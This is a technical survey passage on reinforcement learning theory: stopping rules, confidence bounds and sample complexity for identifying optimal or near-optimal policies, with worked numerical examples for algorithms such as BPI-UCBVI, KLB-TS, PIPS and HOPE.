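Var is the variance of the next state's ceiling under the estimated transitions. It is zero when the next state is certain, or when all possible next states have the same ceiling. The two thresholds are

β = log(3SAH/δ) + S log(8e(n + 1)) and β* = log(3SAH/δ) + log(8e(n + 1)).

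β* lacks the factor S because it protects only one average, that of the optimal value function V*. The term with 36H² has to use the larger β, because it accounts for the fact that the agent does not know V* and works with estimates of it. This term falls like 1/n rather than 1/√n, so for very small ε it stops mattering.

The proof that the rule is correct assumes that all the confidence statements hold after every episode, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm's upper bound is then at least V*. The proof also constructs a lower bound on V^π that the agent never computes, so V* − V^π is at most the difference between the two bounds.

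It remains to show that G covers this distance. At a given state, action and step, the distance equals the expected distance at the next step plus some errors. The ceiling's safety margin contributes 3√(Var β*/n) + 14H²β/n and a fraction 1/H of the next step's distance. The error from averaging V* with estimated probabilities contributes the same amounts again. The difference between V* and the floor also has to be averaged with estimated probabilities, which adds 8H²β/n and another 1/H. These sum to 6√(Var β*/n), 36H²β/n and 1 + 3/H times the next step's distance, which is exactly the recursion for G. By induction from the last step, G₁ is at least the distance at the start. When the agent stops,

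V^π̂ ≥ V* − G₁ ≥ V* − ε.

### The rule and the theorem that bounds τ

The correctness proof does not involve how long training takes. Ménard and colleagues bound τ in a separate theorem. For ε up to 1/S², it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

τ ≤ (H³SA/ε²) × (log(3SAH/δ) + 1) × C₁ + 1,

where C₁ = 5904 e²⁶ × [log(e³⁰ (log(3SAH/δ) + S) H³SA/ε)]². The proof assumes the same event as the correctness proof, so in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs the agent both stops within the bound and returns an ε-optimal policy. The restriction on ε matters only for the bound. The correctness argument never uses it, so the rule is also safe with a larger ε.

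Suppose an environment has S = 5 states, 2 actions and horizon 5, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, which equals 1/S².

| Quantity | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Leading factor of the BPI-UCBVI bound, without C₁ | 7.0 million |
| Earliest point at which BPI-UCBVI can stop | 39 million |
| Full BPI-UCBVI bound | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Full BPI-UCRL bound | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The leading factor omits constants and logarithms, so τ is larger than this factor. At the start state, the term 36H²β/n equals 900β/n, which stays above 0.04 until the agent has tried the recommended first action about 2.2 million times. Each later step adds a similar term, multiplied by 1 + 3/H = 1.6 once for each step back to the start. The resulting weights, 1, 1.6, 2.56, 4.10 and 6.55, add up to 15.8. No pair can have more visits than there have been episodes, so in every environment of this size G₁ exceeds 0.04 until about 39 million episodes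 have passed, even in the best case of deterministic transitions. If the recommended policy's visits spread evenly over the five states from the second step on, the figure rises to nearly 190 million, still without the variance term.

At a thousand episodes per second, 39 million episodes take eleven hours. The full bound of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would take tens of thousands of times the age of the universe. Most of the excess comes from simplifications in the proof, such as replacing (1 + 13/H)^H with its upper limit e¹³, which enters the bound squared. For H = 5 the exact value is about 605 rather than 442,000, and using it would lower the bound by a factor of more than 500,000.

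BPI-UCRL has the worse rate, H⁴SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² compared with H³SA log(1/δ)/ε², but its bound is more than thirteen orders of magnitude smaller here and would also be smaller for any problem of practical size. In the two-step example with ε = 0.01, BPI-UCRL's bound is about 7 × 10¹⁰ episodes, roughly a million times the 71,000 after which the rule would end training.

The two rules also behave differently in easy environments. Suppose that every action gives the same known reward in every state, so that every policy is optimal. BPI-UCRL's upper and lower bounds on value coincide from the start, and the agent stops before the first episode. BPI-UCBVI's term 36H²β/n does not depend on the rewards, so the agent still runs for at least 39 million episodes. BPI-UCBVI is therefore not necessarily the better choice for a small problem, even though its worst-case rate is better.

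### Measured stopping times

Few papers report when such rules actually end training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested BPI-UCRL on a chain of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right for 20 steps, with a 10% chance each time of moving the wrong way, and the only reward is at the right-hand end. They did 48 runs with δ = 0.1, collecting a million transitions (50,000 episodes) in each, and recorded whether and when the rule would have ended training for different values of ε. This is valid because the confidence sets hold at all times.

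The experiment compared BPI-UCRL with RF-UCRL, a variant of Fiechter's algorithm that ignores rewards while exploring. RF-UCRL stops when it can estimate the value of every policy to within ε/2 for every possible reward function, so its output also serves for best policy identification. Its runs were a hundred times longer than BPI-UCRL's, although the proved bounds for the two algorithms have the same form and nearly the same constants. The visit counts show that BPI-UCRL concentrated on the half of the chain that leads to the reward, while RF-UCRL explored both halves, which may explain the difference.

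For an environment of this size, the upper bound in the BPI-UCRL theorem is about 6 × 10¹² episodes even at ε = 1. That is more than a hundred million times the length of the experiment, so the bound is no useful guide to the measured times. Results from one small synthetic environment are weak evidence about others, and Ménard and colleagues report no experiments with BPI-UCBVI.

### A fixed standard instead of V*

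Much of the training these rules require goes toward the upper bound on V*, which has to cover every policy that the agent might have overlooked. Some users don't need such a bound. In *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Li and Cheung (2026) let the user set a standard μ₀ in advance, such as the known recovery rate under an existing medical treatment. The agent has to return a policy worth at least μ₀, or report that none exists.

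Their algorithm explores with BPI-UCRL's confidence sets. If the ceiling is below μ₀, no policy can meet the standard. If the floor under the current policy is far enough above μ₀, that policy becomes a candidate, and the agent tests it on fresh episodes. After N of them, it accepts the candidate if

(average total reward) − √(H² log(2α(log₂ 2N)²/δ)/N) ≥ μ₀,

where α is a constant that increases from one phase of the algorithm to the next. The agent repeats this test after every episode, so here too it needs an interval that holds at all times. The factor (log₂ 2N)² provides that protection cheaply, since after a million episodes it adds only about 6 to the logarithm.

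The exploration phase can have a fairly high error probability because the test is meant to reject bad candidates. The test involves only one average, however large the environment is. For small δ, the expected number of episodes therefore grows like H²/(V* − μ₀)² × log(1/δ), without the factor SA that appears in best policy identification.

The method needs more episodes as the best policy's value V* gets closer to the standard μ₀, and if the two are equal, every algorithm with this guarantee needs infinitely many episodes on average. The user also doesn't learn how much better another policy could be. In the two-step example with μ₀ = 0.45, a policy that starts with a and chooses well in X meets the standard, so the agent can stop without finding out that b is better.

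## Stopping when the optimal policy is identified exactly

Some users want an optimal policy, which means setting ε = 0. A rule that stops when the ceiling meets the floor would then never stop outside trivial cases, because some uncertainty about the environment always remains and keeps the ceiling above the floor. Al Marjani and Proutiere point out that such a rule would work if the agent were told the smallest gap between the best policy and the others, because it could then set ε below that gap. When the environment is unknown, nobody can tell the agent how large the gap is.

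The agent can instead use a sequential hypothesis test to decide when to stop. Its current guess is the policy that would be optimal if its estimates were exactly right. It considers the environments in which this policy is not optimal and stops when the data have made all of them implausible. This can happen long before the agent has an accurate estimate of the policy's value.

### Alternative environments

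An MDP M′ is an alternative to the true environment M if no optimal policy for M is optimal for M′. Alt(M) is the set of all alternatives. The usual definition also requires M′ to give positive probability to everything that can happen in M, since otherwise a single observation could rule out M′.

The simplified agent of the previous section knows everything about the two-step example except p, the probability that b leads to Y. The true value is 0.9. Opening with b is optimal when p is at least 0.8, so the alternatives are the environments with p below 0.8. The earlier minimum of 23 episodes came from the alternative p = 0.7, which is fairly easy to tell from 0.9. Against an alternative with p just below 0.8, each use of b supplies only 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 of evidence, compared with 0.116 for p = 0.7, which raises the minimum to about 72 episodes.

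Larger environments have many more alternatives, but Al Marjani and Proutiere show that the set of alternatives has a simple structure. If M has a single optimal policy, M′ is an alternative exactly when changing that policy's action in one state would improve it in M′. The set therefore splits into S(A − 1) pieces, one for each action that the policy does not take in each state.

The pieces can have awkward shapes, though. Al Marjani and Proutiere give an example with discount factor 0.9, in which action 1 pays r₁ and keeps the agent in its state with probability p₁. After leaving, the agent earns nothing more. If action 2 pays r₂ and never leaves, the two actions are worth r₁/(1 − 0.9p₁) and 10r₂:

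| Environment | r₁ | p₁ | r₂ | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Halfway between them | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.175 | 1.69 | 1.75 |

Action 1 is better in both of the original environments but worse in their average. A search for the hardest alternative can therefore get stuck at one that is harder only than those near it. This does not happen in bandits, because the set of mean rewards for which a given arm is best is convex.

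### A lower bound from a game

The evidence calculation for p works in any environment. Take an algorithm that errs with probability at most δ in every MDP of a class, and let M be an MDP in the class with a single optimal policy. The algorithm returns that policy with probability at least 1 − δ in M, but with probability at most δ in an alternative M′, where the policy is not optimal. To produce this difference, the algorithm must collect at least (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) of evidence, which is never less than log(1/(2.4δ)). At δ = 0.05 the two bounds are 2.65 and 2.12.

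The evidence is a sum over states, actions and steps. Each term is the expected number of visits times KLₕ(s, a), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what M and M′ predict for the reward and the next state. Write wₕ(s, a) for the average probability per episode that the agent visits the pair. The expected number of visits is then E[τ] × wₕ(s, a), and

E[τ] × Σ wₕ(s, a) KLₕ(s, a) ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)) for every M′ in Alt(M).

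The agent has only one set of visit frequencies, which has to work against all the alternatives. The best it can achieve is

Γ = max over w, min over M′ in Alt(M), of Σ wₕ(s, a) KLₕ(s, a),

where w ranges over the frequencies that some policy can produce. This gives the lower bound

E[τ] ≥ Γ⁻¹ log(1/(2.4δ)).

Kone and Jamieson prove the bound in this form for episodic MDPs in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, and they describe Γ as the value of a game. An explorer picks a policy for collecting data, and an adversary then picks the alternative that this policy is worst at excluding. Γ is the evidence per episode when both play optimally. Researchers call 1/Γ the characteristic time of the environment. In the two-step example, an adversary would raise the worse action in Z slightly above the better one, since that comparison takes by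 far the most episodes to settle.

The game has a simple solution when there is one state and two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and means Δ apart. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means. Suppose the explorer gives a share w of the samples to one action and 1 − w to the other. The adversary's best reply is to move both means to a common value between them, where an arbitrarily small further shift reverses their order. Each sample then supplies evidence of w(1 − w)Δ²/2 on average. An equal split maximises this, so Γ = Δ²/8 and

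E[τ] ≥ (8/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)).

For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700 samples. An explorer that gave one action 90% of the samples would need at least 4,700, because the adversary would then mostly move the mean of the less-sampled action. The bound rises to 170,000 samples at Δ = 0.01 and to 17 million at Δ = 0.001, and it grows without limit as Δ goes to 0.

### The likelihood-ratio test

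The lower bound also suggests when to stop. The agent can compare the probability of its data under its estimated environment with their probability under the most favourable alternative. The logarithm of this ratio is

G = min over M′ in Alt(M̂), of Σ n(s, a) KL(s, a),

where M̂ is the estimated environment, n(s, a) counts the visits so far, and the divergences are between M̂ and M′. This is the adversary's side of the game, with estimates in place of the unknown truth and actual visits in place of planned ones. The agent stops once G exceeds a threshold of log(1/δ) plus terms that protect against repeated checking.

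In the example where only p is unknown, suppose b has led to Y in 90% of n tries. The hardest alternative is p = 0.8, so G = 0.0367n. With the threshold from the previous section, the agent can stop after 261 tries, as soon as the data exclude every p below 0.8. BPI-UCRL reaches the same point but continues for about 25,000 more tries.

In a larger MDP, the minimum over alternatives is hard to compute because the set of alternatives has an awkward shape. The three algorithms below handle this differently.

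### KLB-TS: generative access

KL-Ball Track-and-Stop (KLB-TS), by Al Marjani and Proutiere, is for discounted MDPs with a simulator. It replaces the characteristic time by an upper bound U that has an explicit formula. The formula charges each non-optimal action

2/Δ² + max(16 Var/Δ², 6 (MD/Δ)^(4/3)),

where Δ is its action gap, and Var and MD are the variance and the largest deviation from the mean of the next state's optimal value. Actions with small gaps or unpredictable consequences therefore get more samples. The optimal actions share a further allowance equally among the states. As the estimates change, KLB-TS recalculates these target shares and samples the pair that has fallen furthest behind. It also gives every pair a minimum share, in case an early error makes an important pair look unimportant.

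The stopping rule considers each action a that the guess does not take. According to the estimates, a is worse than the recommended action by some gap, and the true environment could close this gap in four ways:

- The reward for a is higher than estimated.
- Action a leads to better states.
- The recommended actions earn less.
- The recommended actions lead to worse states.

For each of these, the agent calculates the largest fraction of the gap that the data still allow it to close. It stops when the four fractions add up to at most 1 for every such action. The agent then returns a wrong policy with probability at most δ, regardless of which pairs it has sampled.

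The rule is safe but needs many samples. Suppose there is one state and two actions with rewards of 0 or 1, means of 0.55 and 0.45, and δ = 0.05. If the observed averages equal the means, the rule stops after about 24,800 samples, while the lower bound is about 420. This is partly because log(1/δ) contributes only 3.0 to a threshold that has reached about 15.5 by then. The rest allows for repeated checking and for testing several statements at once.

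As δ tends to 0, the other terms matter less, and Al Marjani and Proutiere prove that the expected number of samples divided by log(1/δ) is at most 4U in the limit. In their experiments on two randomly generated MDPs, KLB-TS used more than 4U log(1/δ) samples at moderate values of δ and matched that number only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴, a smaller failure probability than anyone training an agent needs.

KLB-TS nevertheless used far fewer samples than BESPOKE, an earlier algorithm by Zanette and colleagues that is designed to find ε-optimal policies. So that BESPOKE could identify the best policy, Al Marjani and Proutiere gave it the smallest action gap as an input, which KLB-TS did not receive. BESPOKE begins by sampling every state-action pair a fixed number of times, and this phase accounted for more than 99% of its samples. For the smaller environment, with two states, two actions and a discount factor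 of 0.5, its formula requires about 4.7 million samples per pair at δ = 0.05.

### Navigate-and-Stop: a single trajectory

Without a simulator, the agent cannot choose its visits freely, because on a continuing trajectory it enters each state as often as it leaves it, apart from the first and last steps. In the Navigate-and-Stop paper, Al Marjani and colleagues restrict the explorer in the game to visit frequencies that satisfy this condition. They then look for the allowed frequencies that minimize the explicit upper bound from KLB-TS, a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. The resulting bound is denoted U₀.

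The agent turns these frequencies into a policy by choosing each action in a state in proportion to its frequency. It recalculates the policy at every step and follows the average of all versions so far, mixed with a decreasing share of random actions.

How quickly that share can fall depends on the layout of the environment. Al Marjani and colleagues describe a chain of states with three actions. One moves the agent a step to the right, and the other two are identical and return it to the start. Taking either of these two at the start gives a small, certain reward. The far end gives a reward only rarely, but its average reward is twice as large. An agent that underestimates the far end will spend its time trying to work out which of the two identical actions is better. If the random share falls too quickly, then with positive probability the agent visits the far end only finitely often and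 never corrects its mistake.

With 10 states, the random share of the mixture can fall no faster than t^(−1/9), where t counts steps. At that rate, it is still about 22% after a million steps. The theorem on stopping times uses a slower schedule, here t^(−1/20), which leaves the share at 50%. If every policy keeps visiting all states, the share can fall almost as fast as 1/t.

The stopping rule is the likelihood-ratio test with G replaced by a lower bound that the agent can compute, so it may stop later than the exact test would. Al Marjani and colleagues prove that the expected stopping time divided by log(1/δ) is at most 2U₀ in the limit as δ goes to 0. They describe this as matching a relaxed lower bound up to a factor of 2, but U₀ can be larger than the characteristic time, so another algorithm might do much better. With an oracle that solved the original game, the bound would be within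 a factor of 2 of the true optimum.

The limit gives little information about the stopping time at ordinary values of δ. For 10 states and 2 actions, with 1,000 visits to each state-action pair, the part of the threshold that covers transitions is about 1,030. The part that depends on δ is 3.7 when δ = 0.05, and would reach 1,030 only when δ was around 10⁻⁴⁴⁷.

In 2026, *Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* gave the first bounds for Navigate-and-Stop that hold at a finite δ, for environments with deterministic rewards. The bounds depend on the characteristic time and on several quantities whose effect disappears as δ goes to 0. One is the connectivity of the environment, which matters in the chain example because it determines how much random exploration the agent needs. Another is the curvature of the optimal characteristic time, which presumably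 reflects how much the agent loses when errors in its estimates lead it to the wrong visit frequencies. Two environments with the same characteristic time can therefore need quite different amounts of data.

### PIPS: sampling the alternatives

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS (Policy Identification via Posterior Sampling), draws alternatives at random instead of computing the hardest one. It is for episodic MDPs with online access. The agent keeps a posterior distribution over environments, which describes the rewards and transitions that remain plausible given the data. It uses the posterior only to explore, and the guarantees do not assume that the environment was drawn from a prior.

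Before each episode, the agent computes the optimal policy of its estimated environment. It then draws environments from a widened posterior until it finds one in which this policy is not optimal. Kone and Jamieson call this environment the challenger. Challengers mostly differ from the estimates where data are scarce, so they indicate what the agent still has to learn.

Next, the agent gives each state-action pair an artificial reward equal to the divergence between the estimated environment and the challenger at that pair. It adjusts its exploration policy slightly to collect more of this reward, so over many episodes it learns to visit the pairs that best distinguish its guess from the alternatives. In a small and shrinking share of episodes, it tries to reach a randomly chosen pair instead.

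Each draw takes a number of operations proportional to S²AH, as does ordinary planning. Some earlier algorithms compare all A^(SH) deterministic policies, which is feasible only for very small problems. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ such policies.

The search for a challenger also provides a stopping rule. The agent stops if its guess is optimal in B environments drawn in a row. B must grow like exp(ηβ) log(t/δ), where t is the number of episodes, β is the threshold of a likelihood-ratio test, and η is 1 without widening and smaller when the posterior is wider. For β = 10, t = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants, this is about 270,000 draws without widening and about 1,800 with η = 0.5. Widening makes challengers more common, so the agent can stop after fewer draws without one.

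Kone and Jamieson prove that, as δ goes to 0, the expected stopping time is at most Γ⁻¹ log(1/δ) plus terms of smaller order. PIPS therefore matches the lower bound exactly in the limit, without the extra factors of KLB-TS and Navigate-and-Stop. The posterior probability that the guess is wrong also falls like e^(−Γt), the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve.

However, correctness is also proved only in the limit. The theorem shows that the error probability divided by δ is at most 1 as δ goes to 0, but gives no such bound for a particular δ such as 0.05. A user who needs a guarantee at that level has to take the stopping rule from another algorithm.

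The experiments do not test the stopping rule, because Kone and Jamieson ran every algorithm without one. They compared PIPS with BPI-UCBVI and with two methods that, like PIPS, explore by drawing from a posterior. At each point in training they checked whether the current recommendation was optimal, and how much value it lost. There were three environments:

- an adaptation of Wagenmaker and colleagues' example, in which the agent has to take poor actions to reach the states it needs to learn about;
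- RiverSwim, a chain of 8 states with the large reward at the far end;
- a combination lock with 10 states and 3 actions, where an agent that acts at random reaches the reward about once in 20,000 episodes.

PIPS had its largest advantage in the environment adapted from Wagenmaker and colleagues, where its competitors rarely reach some of the states because they tend to choose actions that look valuable. These results show that PIPS can find the best policy with fewer episodes, but not how many more it would need to confirm that the policy is best. The experimenters could check each recommendation against the known optimum, which an agent cannot do.

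### Ties

All three algorithms assume that the environment has a single optimal policy. The reason is clearest in a bandit with two arms. If both arms have the same mean, returning either one is correct, yet a valid algorithm must usually run forever.

If the second arm is better by a tiny amount, returning the first arm is a mistake, so the algorithm stops within n samples and returns the first arm with probability at most δ. As the difference shrinks to zero, the distribution of the n samples approaches that of the tied bandit, so the same bound holds there. The bound holds for every n, and the same argument applies to returning the second arm. An algorithm that is valid on all two-armed bandits therefore stops with probability at most 2δ when the arms are tied, which is 10% for δ = 0.05.

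Even when each environment has a single optimal policy, another policy can be arbitrarily close to optimal. For any number of samples, some environment in the class needs more, so no one can give a user a maximum duration in advance.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) shows with a small example that stopping may be impossible even when there is exactly one best policy. The agent follows a continuing trajectory between two states and knows everything except one number θ, which is close to 0. Policy 1 settles in state 1, where the average reward is 2 per step, and collects a reward of 3 on the way if it starts in state 2. Policy 2 settles in state 2, where the average reward is 2 + θ per step, and collects 0 on the way if it starts in state 1.

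If θ is negative, policy 1 has the higher gain, the long-run average reward per step. If θ is positive, policy 2 does. If θ is exactly 0, the gains are equal, but policy 1 collects more reward early on from either starting point, so it is strictly better once the user counts those early rewards. For every θ, then, exactly one of the two policies is best. But no amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0 and not slightly positive, so when θ is 0 the agent can never be sure that policy 1 is best.

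### The theorem for continuing trajectories

Boone and Tuynman study communicating MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They show that, for a given MDP in this class, there is a stopping rule that is valid for every δ and every MDP in the class and stops with probability 1 in the given MDP exactly when that MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy.

A policy is Bellman-optimal if no single change of action raises the long-run average reward, and no change that keeps the average the same earns extra reward along the way. When θ = 0, both policies in the example are Bellman-optimal. Someone following policy 2 who leaves state 2 once earns 3 and then 0 on the way back, less than the 4 they would earn by staying for those two steps. In state 1, waiting one more step before leaving gains nothing in the long run. Policy 1 is better overall, but no single change of action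 improves policy 2.

The proof that uniqueness is necessary has two parts. First, as in the tied bandit, a rule can stop only if some optimal policy stays optimal when the environment changes slightly, because finite data looks nearly the same in two nearly identical environments. Second, if there are several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them can each become the only policy with the highest gain after a slight change. To make this change, Boone and Tuynman lower the reward of every action the chosen policy does not take, then let each action lead to every state with a small probability and adjust the rewards to match. With these transitions, the agent keeps returning to every state, so even a disadvantage it would have suffered only once lowers its long-run average reward.

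Stopping is possible in the same environments however strictly the user defines "optimal". The user may care only about the gain, may also care about rewards on the way, or may ask for Blackwell optimality, which means that the policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

### Being right without knowing it

The agent can find the best policy even when it cannot stop. Boone and Tuynman call an algorithm consistent if the probability that its current recommendation is wrong goes to zero as data accumulate. Their algorithm HOPE is consistent in every communicating MDP, including those where stopping is impossible.

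Recommending the best policy of the estimated environment does not achieve this. If θ = 0, the estimate of θ is positive about half the time, however long training lasts, and in those cases the agent recommends policy 2. HOPE treats differences smaller than t^(−1/4) as ties and breaks them using the rewards on the way. The estimation errors shrink faster than this tolerance, roughly like t^(−1/2), so if θ = 0, the agent eventually settles on policy 1. If θ is not 0, the tolerance eventually falls below the true difference and the agent recommends the policy with the higher gain. This can take a long time, since the tolerance reaches 0.01 only after 100 million steps.

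Boone and Tuynman give HOPE a stopping rule for the environments where stopping is possible. The agent calculates how far the true environment could be from its estimate without changing the unique Bellman-optimal policy, and stops when its confidence set is smaller than that distance. This distance is small if some action gap is small or if the optimal policy takes long to return to the states it keeps visiting. The theorem guarantees that the agent will stop but doesn't bound how long this takes.

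A user who sees HOPE's recommendation stay the same for a long time gains some information but can't conclude that the recommendation is correct. With θ = 0.01, it could remain wrong for tens of millions of steps and then change.

### Why X does no harm

If only the value from the start state counts, the two-step example has two optimal policies, which differ only in X. This apparent tie doesn't prevent the agent from stopping.

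Suppose first that the agent knows that b leads only to Y or Z. After small changes to the environment, b is still ahead of a by almost 0.05, and neither policy ever visits X, so both stay optimal. The agent can safely return either one, even if the two actions in X have exactly the same mean. It must still visit X during training to rule out that an action there is worth more than 0.55, which would make a the better first action. But it doesn't need to find out which of the two actions in X is better.

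An exact tie in Z would be different, because the optimal policy visits Z in one episode out of ten. Slightly raising the mean of either action would make the other suboptimal, so the agent could not safely return either.

If the agent does not know where b can lead, the choice in X matters after all. No finite amount of data can rule out that b leads to X once in a billion episodes, in which case a policy with the worse action in X is slightly suboptimal. The agent therefore has to find the better action, which it can do because the gap is 0.10. If the actions in X were exactly tied, the agent could never stop. The second step of Boone and Tuynman's proof relies on the same fact, that a tie prevents stopping even in a state the policy never visits, as long as the agent cannot rule out a visit.

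### Allowing a small loss

All of these obstacles disappear if the user accepts an ε above 0. If the two actions in Z are tied, the agent can pick either one and only has to show that it is not much worse than the other. A policy that might visit X once in a billion episodes can lose at most a billionth of a unit there, far below any ε that a user would set. In the bandit with two normal arms, the amount of data needed levels off at roughly (8/ε²) log(1/δ) as the gap shrinks, instead of growing without limit.

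Boone and Tuynman also suggest aiming for near-optimal policies in the average-reward setting. In their example with ε = 0.01, the agent can stop once it knows that θ is between −0.01 and 0.01, because both policies then have gains within 0.01 of the best. But this condition covers only the gain. If θ = 0, the agent might return policy 2, whose total reward is 2 lower than policy 1's from state 1 and 1 lower from state 2. This difference does not affect the long-run average, but it might matter to a user planning a short run.

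Stopping with ε above 0 does not require the user to know anything about the environment in advance. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) gives algorithms that do this both with a simulator and online. Wang's algorithm for a continuing trajectory stops when a test computed from the agent's own data succeeds.

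Many results for average rewards depend on the span of the optimal bias, which measures how much the starting state affects the total reward. This span can be much smaller than the diameter, but Tuynman and colleagues prove that no online algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in S, A and the span. In one of their examples, the policy that is best in the long run does worse than another for the first N steps, and an agent that does not know N cannot tell how long to keep trying the long-run best policy.

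## Sample complexity in the worst case

For ε above 0, there is a limit to how much data any environment of a given size can demand. The worst-case sample complexity, or minimax rate, is the number of episodes that the best possible algorithm needs in the hardest environment with S states, A actions and horizon H. For episodic MDPs whose transitions may change from step to step, it is of order

(H³SA/ε²) × log(1/δ) episodes.

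In the worst case, the number of episodes needed scales as SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. With 100 states, 10 actions, horizon 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 96 million episodes before any constant factor. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. BPI-UCBVI attains it, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is at most 1/S².

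### Where the factors come from

Reducing the failure probability δ takes few extra samples, because the number required grows only with log(1/δ), while halving the error tolerance ε takes four times as many. The factor SA arises because any action in any state could affect which policy is best.

The factor H³ takes more explaining. Suppose the agent has n samples of every action in every state at every step. Its estimate of the average value of the next state is off by about √(Var/n), where Var is the variance of that value. The reward still to come can be as large as H, so Var can be of order H² and the error at one step of order H/√n. If the error were this large at all H steps, the total would be of order H²/√n, and keeping it below ε would require n of order H⁴/ε².

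The variance cannot be as large as H² at every step, however. Chen and colleagues show that the variances at the individual steps, averaged over a policy's trajectories, add up to the variance of the total reward. That is at most H², so the variance averages at most H per step. The errors then add up to at most H × √(H/n), and n = H³/ε² is enough to bring this down to ε. An episode supplies one sample at each step, so covering all SA pairs n times at every step takes at least nSA = H³SA/ε² episodes.

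BPI-UCRL's bound has H⁴ instead of H³ because the algorithm does not use the variances. BPI-UCBVI uses them, but a smaller term in its bound still contains S, so the theorem covers only ε ≤ 1/S², where that term is negligible. With 100 states, ε can be at most 0.0001.

The restriction comes from the algorithm, not the problem. UCB-VI, the regret algorithm on which BPI-UCBVI builds, has regret of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ after K episodes. In the environment with 100 states, 10 actions and horizon 20, the second term is larger for the first 80 billion episodes. Chen and colleagues describe a refinement, MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), whose regret has the best possible order for any number of episodes. A user can draw a few of MVP's past policies at random and test them on fresh episodes, as described earlier for low-regret algorithms. This gives the H³SA/ε² rate for every ε, up to logarithmic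 factors.

### One better action among many

The proof of the lower bound uses environments that behave like a bandit with a very large number of arms. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it may stay for up to about H/3 steps. It then walks down a tree, where each action leads to a different branch, to one of at least S/4 leaves. There it takes one more action and moves to a good or a bad state, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from a fixed late step onwards, so waiting doesn't reduce the total reward the agent can collect.

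Every action in every leaf leads to the good state with probability one half, except that one action in one leaf, at one particular step, may have a slightly higher probability. The agent has to find this combination of step, leaf and action among roughly HSA/12 possibilities. The good state is worth at least H/3, so a loss of ε corresponds to a difference in probability of order ε/H, and detecting that difference takes about H²/ε² tries per combination. The total is therefore of order H³SA/ε².

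The smallest version has horizon 6, 2 actions and 6 states: the waiting state, the root of the tree, two leaves, the good state and the bad state. The agent can leave the waiting state at step 1 or 2, go to either leaf and take either action there, so there are eight combinations. Suppose the special combination reaches the good state with probability 0.6 and the others reach it with probability 0.5. The good state gives a reward of 1 in each of two steps, so the best policy has value 1.2, and every deterministic policy that misses the special combination has value 1.0.

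Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the algorithm outputs deterministic policies. It must return the special combination in at least 95% of runs, whichever one it is. In a neutral environment, all eight combinations have probability 0.5. Each output uses only one combination, so the algorithm returns each one in at most an eighth of runs on average. When a combination becomes special, the data must provide enough evidence to raise this share from 12.5% to 95%. That takes about 2.25, by the calculation used earlier for action b. Each try provides 0.0204, so the algorithm needs about 110 tries of each combination, or about 880 episodes in total. The total is higher if the algorithm favours some combinations in the neutral environment.

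Every policy is optimal in the neutral environment, so all 880 episodes go into verification, as nearly all of the data did in the bandit with 100,000 arms.

The theorem's general formula, (1/3456)(H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ), gives only 225 episodes here because the proof rounds down in several places. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is much wider. At ε = 0.04, the calculation gives about 5,600 episodes, while BPI-UCBVI cannot stop before 39 million in an environment with one state and one step fewer. The two bounds agree on how the required number of episodes grows, but leave the number itself uncertain by a factor of thousands.

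If the transitions are the same at every step, the better action no longer depends on when the agent arrives, so the agent can pool its data across steps. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues remove the waiting state in this case, which leaves about SA combinations instead of HSA, and the lower bound becomes (H²SA/ε²) log(1/δ).

The construction also needs episodes long enough for the agent to reach the bottom of the tree. For short horizons, S in the lower bound is replaced by a number of order A^(H/3 − 2). With 4 actions and horizon 20, this is about 645, even if the environment has a million states.

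The same environments also give a lower bound for algorithms that only guarantee a limit on their number of mistakes. Suppose an algorithm follows a deterministic policy in each episode and makes at most T mistakes. A user could run it for 2T + 1 episodes and return the policy it followed most often. In these environments every policy except the optimal one is a mistake, so the returned policy would be optimal. T must therefore also grow like (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ). This argument fails in environments with many near-optimal policies, because the agent may spread its good episodes among them.

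### What a simulator saves

With generative access, the agent could skip the waiting state and the tree and sample the leaves directly. In the small example, the lower bound would fall from 880 episodes, or about 5,300 transitions, to 880 calls to the simulator.

Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, show that this saving holds in general when δ is very small. They analyse the simplest algorithm that uses a simulator, which samples every action N times in every state at every step and then plans as if the estimated model were exact. The algorithm has no stopping rule, since the user fixes N in advance.

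Their proof treats the data as a collection of small worlds. Picking one of the N samples for each combination of state, action and step gives a complete deterministic environment, in which every policy earns a definite total reward. That reward is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, and the policy's value in the estimated model is the average over all such worlds. The worlds overlap, but one can sort them into groups of N that share no samples, so the average is as reliable as Hoeffding's inequality makes an average of N independent episodes. A policy's estimate is then off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−Nε²/(2H²)). There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, so all the estimates are accurate together with probability at least 1 − δ when

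N = (2H²/ε²) × (SH ln A + ln(2/δ)).

Multiplying by the SAH combinations gives a total of order

(H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) + (H⁴S²A/ε²) log A calls.
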